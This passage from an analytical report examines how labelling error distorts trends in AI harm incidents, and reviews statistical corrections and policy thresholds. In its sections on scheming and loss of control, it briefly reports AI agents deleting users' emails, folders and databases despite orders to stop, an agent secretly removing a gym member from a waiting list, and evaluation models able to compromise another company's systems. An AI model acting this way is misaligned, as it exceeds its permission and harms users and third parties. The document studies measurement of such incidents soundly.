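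- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI
- a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms

The last two were responsible for the jump. Individual cases only tripled, from two to six.

OpenAI's statement shouldn't have counted as a record of harmful replies. It gives the number of people who show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is part of the exposure and doesn't show how often the chatbot responded badly. Misclassifying one entry like this can outweigh every correct decision about the others.

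The same problem affected a search for deepfake investment scams. Matching entries rose from 13 to 21, but the upper estimate of people harmed rose from 1,101 to 970,166. To measure a trend, analysts should count individual cases separately from composite reports, because even full agreement about harm type or severity would not correct a total like this.

Under Mengesha and colleagues' own procedure, the analyst should abstain if either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had only two for self-harm. They still describe the database figures as consistent in direction with their main estimate. This weakens the main result only slightly, because they use the database only as a minimum, and even 110,025 is far below their estimate of 4 million.

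The framework works better where identifying the harm takes less judgement. Companies in the US have to report certain crashes of self-driving cars to a regulator, such as those in which an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" got a weight of 91%. Three other cases were unclassifiable: deepfake investment scams, AI-assisted cyberattacks on financial firms, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

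### Scheming incidents rose from 65 to 319 a month

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 scheming-related incidents on X in the month starting 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month starting 9 February 2026.

A constant error rate can't explain this rise. The labelling model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 31,159 posts in the first month and about 53,450 in the last. If 0.2% of posts had produced a false incident in both months, there would have been about 62 false incidents in the first month and 107 in the last. Those would account for almost all of the first month's incidents but leave more than 200 of the last month's unexplained.

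A change in the error rate could still explain the trend. If the false-positive rate tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, the last month would have about 320 false incidents, which would account for the whole reported total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model on 52 posts, far too few to detect such a change.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the same model and prompt for every post, so the annotator didn't change, but the posts may have. Over the five months they studied, AI companies released a series of models that can act on a user's files and accounts, and a free tool called OpenClaw made it easy to set up such agents. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, it may have ignored its instructions or misunderstood them. They call this ambiguity perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. If such doubtful cases became more common, the same model would make more mistakes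 per thousand posts.

Some of the incidents look doubtful. In one, a script deleted about ten times as many bookmarks as its user intended. In another, Claude deleted a Downloads folder because it hadn't checked some shortcuts that pointed there. From these short descriptions, both could be ordinary bugs, even though the prompt told the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues have a good answer to a different objection, that people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. Incidents rose 4.9 times, while posts that passed the initial screening rose 1.7 times and negative posts about AI rose 1.3 times. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the daily number of both kinds of post. The adjusted growth was still highly statistically significant.

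These adjustments are based on the number of posts, not on how accurately the model scored them, so they can't rule out a rise in the false-positive rate. They also can't show whether users started posting better evidence. A user who once complained in a sentence might now attach the screenshot that a post needs to score 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting, or wider use of AI agents, could explain the rise.

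Mistakes in merging duplicates seem less important. The 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop became a single incident. But five posts about the coding tool Replit became five incidents, although two describe the same deleted database, two describe the same deleted code and one is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. None of the five dates from the final month, so these errors would make the rise look slightly smaller.

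The most useful check would be to count only the incidents that scored above the cut-off of 5, which 182 of the 698 did (152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8). If the rise came mainly from doubtful posts that just reached the cut-off, the number of higher-scoring incidents should have grown much more slowly than the rest. If it grew as fast, there should be about 17 in the first month and 83 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report the scores only for the whole period, so readers can't tell which happened.

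They set an even higher standard in their prompt, where they tell the model that scores of 7 to 9 should be a reliable indicator of trends. Only 30 incidents scored that high. If the number of these incidents grew at the same rate, there would be about three in the first month and 14 in the last, enough to suggest a rise but not to measure it well.

### Did scheming double again in July?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported that the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) also reported the increase.

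| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| Previous peak, March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

The increase in July looks dramatic mainly because June was low. The daily rate in July was almost the same as in February and March, and the new record for the 30 days to 7 August is only about 8% above the old one. Mengesha and colleagues warn that comparing two periods hides any rise and fall between them. Comparing March with July would hide the dip, and comparing June with July would leave out the earlier peak.

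The rate fell by about half between March and June, then nearly doubled. Steady growth in the use or ability of AI agents wouldn't produce this pattern by itself, so changes in what people post, or in how the observatory collects and scores posts, may partly explain it. Readers can't repeat the calculation above for July because neither news report gives the number of posts screened, the distribution of scores or the model that scored them.

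According to Eastern Eye (2026), software developers posted most of this year's cases, and the observatory believes it misses many others because users have to notice an incident, recognise its significance and post about it on X. The share of incidents it misses could easily change as more people hear about the problem, which would distort the trend.

Shaffer Shane told The News International that real-world evidence of such behaviour already exists. In one case, an OpenClaw agent secretly removed a gym member from a waiting list so that its user could get into a morning class. A single well-documented case is enough to show that such behaviour occurs, even if the reported trend is wrong, but it cannot show that the behaviour is becoming more common.

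The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also lists the July figure as an incident. The single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 incidents. It adds one to a count of entries but more than 300 to a count of individual incidents, some of which may also have their own entries.

### Has toxic content become more severe?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative claims that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years. It bases this claim on the AI Incident Tracker, which labels fewer incidents "negligible" each year. MIT notes that the 2026 World Disasters Report and TIME magazine have both used the tracker's results.

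The weighted kappa of 0.31 between MIT's two reviewers is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the claim. If the reviewers' disagreements are random and stable, they mostly average out over hundreds of incidents and are more likely to hide a trend than to create one. The figure is also weak evidence of how well the reviewers agree on toxic content, because at most ten of their 100 pairs of scores were for this type of harm.

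A more basic problem is that "negligible" can also mean no harm of that type. As in the earlier example of privacy harm, "negligible" labels may have become less common only because more of the recorded incidents now involve toxic content, so the claim could be wrong even if every label were correct.

A fairly small labelling error could also produce the trend. If one incident in ten gets a 2 but would have got a 1 seven years earlier, the share of "negligible" labels drops by ten percentage points. Spot checks of the original Tracker found errors of at least one point in about a fifth of incidents. These errors were more common for harms that depend on how a journalist describes an event, and toxic content is probably one of those harms. An article from seven years ago might quote one offensive remark by a chatbot, while a recent one might include dozens of screenshots. A language model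 could reasonably give the recent article a higher score even if the chatbots were equally bad.

MIT can at least rule out a change of annotator by relabelling the whole archive. The claim may also be true, since apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, like the one students used in Almendralejo, were much rarer seven years ago.

MIT could test the claim by giving incidents with no toxic content a separate label and comparing the scores of the rest from year to year. If a growing share of those scored 3 or more, that would be the first real evidence of rising severity, though someone would still need to check that the model scored old and new reports the same way.

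## How can a trend be corrected for labelling error?

Anyone who knows how often annotators miss true cases and add false ones can work backwards from the observed share of a harm to the true share. Epidemiologists do this when a medical test is imperfect, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is the equation for the observed share, rearranged:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

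Suppose annotators label 6.1% of incidents as discrimination, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected share is (0.061 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.031 ÷ 0.77, or about 4.0%.

### How uncertain is the corrected share?

Researchers rarely know the error rates exactly, so they estimate them from a validation sample, a set of items with careful reference labels. Suppose the sample contains 100 true cases, of which annotators caught 80, and 200 non-cases, of which they wrongly labelled six. Six mistakes are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. A rate of 1.1% gives a corrected share of 6.3%, while a rate of 6.4% gives −0.4%, which is impossible. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here, since any value from 71% to 87% gives a corrected share between 3.7% and 4.6%.

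Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula that combines these uncertainties:

variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of incidents in the main data, and m and r are the numbers of true cases and non-cases in the validation sample. With 1,000 incidents, the 95% interval for the corrected share is about 0.5% to 7.6%. If the error rates were known exactly, it would be 2.1% to 6.0%. Labelling a million more incidents would narrow the first interval only to about 1.1% to 7.0%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 non-cases in the validation sample.

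According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, this simple interval performs poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a better one for language models that label other models' answers. It adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. For the discrimination example it gives 0% to 7.4%, so the data are compatible with almost no discrimination.

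Corrections to real data can be just as imprecise. Edwards and colleagues used a rapid test to estimate what share of pregnant women in an East African survey had HIV. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the corrected figure was 2.4%. But the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error was 3.7 percentage points. A simple 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%.

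Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the correction often gives negative estimates. Sometimes this is due to chance. It can also mean that the annotators have a lower false positive rate on the real data than on the validation sample, so the validation error rates are wrong for the real data. Replacing a negative estimate with zero makes the chart look sensible but hides this possible problem.

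### Why does each year need its own error rates?

Labelling error rates measured once can correct every year's data if the rates stay the same. If they change, the correction can make a false trend worse.

In an earlier example, the true share of discrimination stayed at 2%, but specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and the observed share rose from 4.5% to 7.5%. Correcting both years with the first year's error rates gives 2.0% and 5.8%. Discrimination then appears to have nearly tripled, compared with an apparent rise of about two-thirds before the correction, because the correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates along with any real change.

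Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. A third model, Mistral Large, marked the answers, and it marked Qwen's much more accurately than Gemma's. Its raw marks placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the error larger, placing Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that was far from the true difference.

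The same could happen when comparing two years instead of two models. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each group, along with the difference between the groups and a confidence interval for that difference. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are the same, because a small validation sample will nearly always produce such an interval.

Using separate error rates removes the false trend but makes the estimate much less precise. For the biology questions, it gave a difference of −0.2 points with an interval from −64 to +53. The problem is less extreme for the discrimination data. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, and each year had 1,000 incidents and its own validation sample of 100 true cases and 200 non-cases, the corrected rise would be 2 points with an interval of about −3 to +7, so the researcher could not tell whether discrimination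 had gone up.

### Blind relabelling

Another approach is to keep the annotators' standard from changing in the first place, by having the same people label items from every year at once:

1. Draw a random sample of items from each year.
2. Remove the dates, the old labels and any other clues to when each item was written.
3. Mix the years together in random order, with some items included twice.
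4. Have one panel label everything, each person working alone, under one codebook.
5. Compare the years only after all the labels are final.

The random order matters because a panel that worked through the archive year by year might slowly widen its idea of discrimination, as the students in Levari and colleagues' study did with blue dots, which would look like a trend. In a random order, any such change affects all years about equally. The repeated items show how consistent each person is.

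The new labels can be quite different from the old ones. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a medical review, describes a study in which one specialist reread 1,858 prostate biopsies from 1990–1992 about a decade later. Pathologists had originally given 454 of them a Gleason score of 6, a measure of how abnormal the tissue looks. The specialist reclassified 171 of the 454 (38%). Changing standards may explain only part of this difference, because the specialist was also a different person from the original pathologists. Including recent biopsies in the same blind reading would have separated the two explanations, since a specialist who grades more harshly than other people would do so on recent biopsies too.

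A language model can do the relabelling, provided that the same model labels the items from every year. Blinding is never perfect, because an item's content can give away its year even when the date is removed. An incident involving ChatGPT, for example, can't be from 2019. The panel may also make more mistakes on some years' items than on others, for example because new products are harder to understand. And blind relabelling can't restore details that old news reports left out.

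Labelling errors also increase the number of labels needed to detect a trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true share from 2% to 4%, a panel that made no mistakes would need to label about 1,140 incidents per year. A panel with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 would need to label about 3,300 per year, because its errors shrink the measured difference and add noise. That is about twice the number of incidents in the whole AI Incident Database.

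### Can annotators' error rates be estimated without reference labels?

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each annotator's error rates when the true labels are unknown. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing much. It estimates each annotator's error rates as if the current guesses were right, then uses those error rates to update the probability of each possible label for each item.

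Suppose the method estimates that 2% of incidents involve discrimination and that each of three annotators has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If only one of the three labels an incident as discrimination, the probability that it really is discrimination is about 2%. If two do, it is 75%, and if all three do, it is over 99%.

The method needs at least three annotators. Yes-or-no labels from two annotators provide only three independent numbers (the shares of incidents in three of the four possible combinations), but the method has to estimate five: the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. With three annotators, the labels provide seven independent numbers and the method has seven to estimate.

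This only works if the annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose 2% of incidents involve discrimination, and another 2% look as if they do because journalists used a misleading phrase. Three annotators label all of these incidents "yes" and all the others "no". Because they agree perfectly, the method estimates that 4% of incidents involve discrimination and that nobody makes mistakes. If a fourth annotator notices the misleading phrase and labels only the true cases "yes", the method estimates that this person, the only accurate one, misses half of all discrimination.

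Adding annotators doesn't help if they share the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that methods that assume annotators are independent can assign a wrong label with arbitrarily high confidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case where such a method assigns the opposite of the true label with near certainty, even when given the correct error rate for every annotator.

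Language models suit this method poorly because they share many mistakes. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote of nine models was 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of this kind of gap. Newer models may be no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was 91–93% accurate on one set of comparisons. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. On a safety dataset, the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent models.

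Labelling error is also harder to correct when a harm is rare. In simulations of tests for a parasitic disease, *Latent Class Analysis* found that estimates of prevalence and sensitivity could be very unreliable when the disease was rare and no reference labels were available. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests using Dawid–Skene when kappa between models is below 0.4. But kappa is often that low simply because a harm is rare, so researchers who follow this advice could end up using the method where it is least reliable.

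Dawid–Skene is still useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating a single imperfect test as correct. The method can also show that one annotator is much harsher than the others. For a trend, though, the main worry is that all the annotators have become harsher together, which the method can't detect.

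### Combining many machine labels with a few careful ones

Researchers can catch mistakes that models share by comparing some of the models' labels with reference labels from people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a simple way to use the comparison. Applied to a share, it is:

corrected share = model's share in all the data + (reference share − model's share) in the validation sample

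Suppose a model labels 6.1% of 10,000 chatbot replies as biased. Experts then label a random 500 of these replies and find 20 biased (4.0%), while the model flagged 30 of the same 500 (6.0%). The model's figure is 2 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share is 6.1% − 2.0% = 4.1%. This correction is right on average however inaccurate the model is, as long as the 500 replies are a random sample, and it doesn't require estimates of the model's sensitivity or specificity.

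But the experts' labels alone already gave 4.0%, so it's fair to ask what the other 9,500 replies added. If the model caught 16 of the 20 biased replies, the margins of error are as follows:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Experts' 500 labels alone | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points |

The simple version of prediction-powered inference added nothing, and Rogan–Gladen did worse than using the experts' labels alone. The last method, from *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the model's labels get. It starts with the experts' 4.0% and adds only a fraction of the difference between the model's share in all the data and its share in the sample. Here the best fraction is about a half, and the result is as precise as an estimate from about 800 expert labels. If the model were useless, the fraction would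 be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the experts' labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples of this kind. Lee and colleagues worked out when a model's labels, corrected with Rogan–Gladen, give a better estimate than human labels alone. By their formula, if the true share is 4%, the model needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 97% each, even with unlimited machine labels. None of the models they tested on comparisons between chatbots was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

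One advantage of Rogan–Gladen, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that it stays accurate when the validation sample has a different share of true cases from the real data, provided that the error rates are the same. Researchers can therefore include extra examples of a rare harm in the sample. Prediction-powered inference doesn't allow this in its simple form, and its correction from one year can be wrong the next even if the model hasn't changed. In the discrimination example, if the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the first year's correction gives 3.5% for the second year. With either method, the safe course is to draw a new validation sample every year.

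#### Choosing which items the experts check

A random sample wastes much of the experts' time when a harm is rare, because almost everything in it is harmless. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed, lets researchers check suspicious items more often. They have to know each item's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero. For items that experts check, the corrected label is:

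corrected label = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) ÷ chance of selection

Items that experts did not label keep the label predicted by a statistical model trained on the experts' labels. Averaging the corrected labels within each year gives the trend. Individual corrected labels can be odd values, such as −1 or 100, but the averages are right in large samples.

The division is also the method's weak point. Suppose experts check half of the incidents that a model flagged and one in 100 of the rest. A single missed case found among the unflagged incidents then counts as about 100 cases. In a year with 1,000 incidents, that raises the corrected share by about 10 percentage points.

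*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was better on average, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than using the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Even so, leaving the machine labels uncorrected is risky. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. However, Baumann and colleagues warn that corrections mainly prevent false findings and do not control the risk of missing a real difference. A corrected trend could therefore miss a real rise in harm.

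Researchers can improve the correction slightly by using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. A reply rated 55% likely to be biased gets the same label as one rated 99% likely, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that discarding this difference makes the correction less efficient.

#### What if the experts are wrong too?

All these corrections treat the reference labels as correct. Omar and colleagues point out that if people and a model make the same mistake, a test that uses the people's labels as its reference can't reveal it. These corrections can't remove it either.

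Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial solution. Two people label the validation sample, and an expert adjudicates some of the items. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the two people's labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In their tests, the method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated items alone.

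The expert has to check some of the items on which the two people agreed, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes that both people made. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert. In the study of chatbots and disability, for instance, a fifth person settled the disputed replies. Chew and Williams say that for subjective labels, the "true" label is whatever the expert would decide under the agreed procedure, which may not be the right answer.

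### How large must a validation sample be?

It depends on how small a change in the error rates researchers need to detect. For a false-positive rate that rises from f₁ to f₂, the standard formula is:

non-cases per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] ÷ (f₂ − f₁)²

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. *Statistical primer* has a slightly more complicated version that gives nearly the same answers.

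| Change to detect | Items needed per period |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate from 3% to 6% | About 745 true non-cases |
| False-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.6% | About 3,900 true non-cases |
| Sensitivity from 80% to 70% | About 290 true cases |

The first row is the change that made discrimination appear to rise by two-thirds, and a well-funded project could manage it. The second is the change that could explain the whole reported rise in AI scheming, but 3,900 posts per month is a lot for expert reviewers. The third number, 290, counts only true cases. If only 2% of incidents involve the harm, a random sample would need about 14,500 incidents to include that many.

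Checking for false positives takes less work, because they can only be among the items that the model flagged. Reviewers could check all 384 scheming incidents from the first and last months of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data, mixed with some posts that scored just below the cut-off, without knowing any item's month or score. That would show how much of the rise came from false incidents, with a tenth of the work or less. Estimating how many real incidents the model missed would still take a large sample of unflagged posts.

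A large company can check its labels regularly. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has run its measurements daily for more than a year and continues to validate them against reference labels. Labelling with a language model was about 15 times faster than human review and more than 90% cheaper, which leaves more money for expert labels.

It is better to include the uncertainty about each year's error rates in the corrected trend than to assume the rates are equal because a test found no significant difference. The test may have missed a real change.

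### What if there is no single correct label?

Correcting for labelling error requires a reference label, but for some harms no single label is justified. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that when items are ambiguous, the usual practice of reducing several ratings to one label can lead researchers to choose a labelling model that performs up to 34% worse than the best alternative.

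To correct a trend for labelling error, researchers can calculate it under every label rule that someone could reasonably defend. Suppose five annotators, two of them disabled, label every reply in a study of how a chatbot treats disabled users. All five consider openly insulting replies harmful, but only the two disabled annotators also object to pitying ones. Insulting replies fall from 10% to 6% of the total, while pitying replies rise from 5% to 12%.

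| Label rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five say "harmful" | 10% | 6% |
| At least one says "harmful" | 15% | 18% |
| Average of all individual labels | 12% | 10.8% |
| Disabled annotators only | 15% | 18% |
| Other annotators only | 10% | 6% |

A company that published only the majority vote could announce that harmful replies had fallen by 40%, even though its disabled users had seen them rise by 20%. An average would also hide this rise, because it would suggest a small improvement that neither group experienced. Publishing the results for both groups would lead readers to find that insults had become rarer and pity more common.

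A rule belongs in the table only if researchers can justify it without knowing which trend it produces and apply it in the same way to every year. They should also write down their rules before they calculate any trends, because otherwise they could leave out the inconvenient ones.

If a trend has the same direction under every rule for deciding what counts as harm, researchers can report that direction with some confidence and give a range for the size of the trend. If the direction changes between rules, the finding is that it depends on what counts as harm. Each rule also needs its own correction, because a model's labels may match one group's judgements much better than another's.

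Reporting results separately for each group takes more data than reporting a single result. Detecting a rise from 15% to 18% in the share of replies that disabled annotators consider harmful would take about 2,400 replies per year, even if the annotators were perfectly consistent. A study with only two disabled annotators would also mostly measure those two people's views rather than the group's.

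## How reliable must labels be before a trend guides policy?

Even a carefully corrected trend leaves some doubt, so policymakers still have to decide whether to act on it. Trusting a trend only if its labels reach a minimum level of agreement, such as Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80, would be easy to enforce but would mean rejecting some sound trends and accepting some false ones.

### Why not set a minimum kappa?

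The 0.80 reliability threshold began with Krippendorff's observation that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower, according to *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008). Krippendorff also warned that this reasoning holds only if the disagreements are random. Researchers who train language software adopted the threshold but rarely checked whether the disagreements in their own data were random.

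Reidsma and Carletta ran a simulation to find out how much annotator errors matter. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with a true label and a feature that partly predicted it. They added errors to the labels to imitate a human annotator, then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested the network on the other 1,000 against both the simulated annotator's labels and the true ones. They made 200 sets of labels, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1.

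When the errors were random, they could leave the network's predictions unaffected even if kappa was very low. The network was then more accurate than it seemed, because some of its correct answers were marked wrong where the annotator had made a mistake. When the annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too and could seem more accurate than it was. Accuracy was overestimated in this way only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the feature was a very strong predictor of the label, but it could be overestimated even when kappa was above 0.80 if the feature was a weak predictor.

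Labeling errors can create a false trend in a label's share if they change over time, but not if annotators overuse the label to the same degree every year. A single kappa doesn't show whether the errors changed.

Different measures of agreement can also rank the same sets of labels in opposite orders. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs who reviewed prisoners' medical notes agreed with each other on 92.9% of 3,447 cases about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was 0.12. GPs and the research team agreed on 69.0% of 335 cases, but kappa was 0.37. The choice of measure could therefore determine which set of labels meets a minimum standard for agreement.

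The direction of the disagreements is more informative than either number. The GPs often saw harm where the research team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone. If GPs had labelled one year and the research team the next, avoidable harm would probably have appeared to fall. Reidsma and Carletta recommend checking disagreements for patterns like this.

### How much drift would explain the trend?

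A more useful test compares the observed change with the largest change that labelling error could plausibly have produced. It follows from the equation for the observed share. If the true share p stays the same, then:

largest change from drift = p × (possible change in Se) + (1 − p) × (possible change in the false-positive rate)

The trend stands if the observed change is larger than this amount plus the margin of sampling error. This rule is a proposal based on the arithmetic, not an established standard.

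Suppose the share of incidents labelled severe rises from 8% to 12%. In the first year, sensitivity is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 3%, so the true share is about 6.5%. Sensitivity is stable, but the false-positive rate may have risen by two points, which could account for about 1.9 points (0.935 × 2) of the increase. Whether the remaining 2.1 points are more than sampling error depends on how many incidents annotators labelled.

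| Incidents per year | Possible drift | Sampling error | Total | Does a rise of 4 points stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points | 5.6 points | No |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 4.5 points | No |
| 3,000 | 1.9 points | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 2.7 points | Yes |

The rise passes with about 1,500 or more incidents per year. A possible ten-point drift in sensitivity would also add another 0.6 points and make the result for 3,000 incidents borderline. If the false-positive rate could have drifted by more than about 4.3 points, no number of incidents would be enough.

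This test doesn't use kappa. Two annotators with these error rates and independent mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.49 in the first year, far below Krippendorff's minimum, but with 10,000 incidents per year the trend would still pass. A trend based on labels from a pair with a kappa of 0.90 could fail if both annotators had become much harsher.

Passing the test supports the direction of the trend more than its size. Ignoring sampling error, the true share of severe incidents in the second year would be 9.3% if the false-positive rate had risen to 5%, and 13.9% if it had fallen to 1%. The share could therefore have grown by 44%, or it could have more than doubled.

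The limit on drift should come from validation samples or blind relabelling in each period. Without those, researchers can publish the smallest drift that would overturn their finding, so that readers can judge how likely it is. With 1,000 incidents per year, that drift is a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the false-positive rate, or roughly 14 extra false positives. Researchers who choose a limit without evidence should set it before they calculate the trend. The test covers only labelling, not changes in reporting or AI use.

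### Which decisions need stronger evidence?

A government that starts an investigation can stop it cheaply if the trend turns out to be false. A new rule may force companies to redesign their products, and repealing it can take years. It makes sense to act when the probability that the trend is real is greater than:

cost of acting on a false trend ÷ (cost of acting on a false trend + cost of ignoring a real one)

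Suppose ignoring a real rise in harm would do 20 units of damage. If an unnecessary investigation would do 1 unit, it is worth starting one when the probability of a real rise is above about 5%. If an unnecessary rule would do 10 units, the probability should be above 33%, and if it would do 40, above 67%. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but the same trend can justify an investigation without justifying a rule.

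The table suggests what researchers should show for each kind of trend claim. It too is a proposal rather than an established standard.

| Kind of claim | Before investigating | Before changing a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | The rules for including and merging reports did not change, and composite reports are separate | Editors who rescreen a blind sample from both periods still find a rise, and extra reporting can't explain it |
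| Share by harm type | The categories did not change, or someone relabelled the old incidents | The rise exceeds possible drift, and confusion with similar categories can't explain it |
| Share above a severity cut-off | The rise doesn't come only from incidents that just reach the cut-off | The rise exceeds possible drift at that cut-off and also appears with a higher one |
| Average severity | "No harm" and "slight harm" have separate labels | One panel rescores both periods blind and finds a rise among incidents that involved the harm |
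| Harm per use | The definitions of a harmful case and a use did not change | Error rates are known for the products in each period, and use has an independent measure |

Relaxing a rule because harm seems to be falling belongs in the right-hand column too. Under Mengesha and colleagues' framework, an "escalating" verdict means an urgent response is needed, possibly including regulation, while a "receding" one may mean no further intervention is needed. A false "receding" verdict could therefore do as much damage as a false "escalating" one. Mengesha and colleagues also treat "unclassifiable" as a useful result, because it shows where better monitoring is needed.

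### Should policymakers ever act on weak labels?

The best argument for acting on unreliable labels is that waiting for reliable ones can take too long. With samples as small as the AI Index's incident counts for 2024 and 2025, a rise in the share of severe incidents from 8% to 12% would be within the margin of sampling error (about 4.8 points) even if every label were correct. Policymakers who insisted on a statistically significant trend would have to ignore most warnings from a database this small.

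Some warnings can justify action without a trend. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an OpenAI security evaluation in the summer of 2026 that lacked the safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers soon identified similar incidents that were previously undiscovered or undisclosed. One clear case was enough to justify a search, but a chart of incidents by date of discovery would have shown a sudden rise even if they had been happening at a steady rate.

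The main argument against acting is that wrong labels send money and attention to the wrong problem. In Britain, for example, stalking offences have different maximum sentences, and a detective is expected to investigate the more serious ones. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, explains that if a police force records the wrong offence, the case goes to the wrong officer. A safety agency that mistook fraud for disinformation could misdirect a whole budget in the same way.

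Using a statistic to judge people can also change how they label. Some police forces used to link crime recording to performance targets, which gave officers a reason to record fewer crimes. An AI company could have a similar reason to label fewer replies harmful if a regulator based penalties on the company's harm rate. And if a policy proves to be based on bad data, people may continue to distrust the data even after the data improve.

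These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. The need for early warning supports investigations, extra monitoring and better labels, all of which are fairly easy to reverse. The risk of misdirected rules and lost trust is a reason to require stronger evidence before writing a rule. A very severe harm might justify a rule before good labels exist, but the case would be stronger if it relied on well-documented incidents instead of a doubtful trend.

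### Hospital harm that didn't clearly fall

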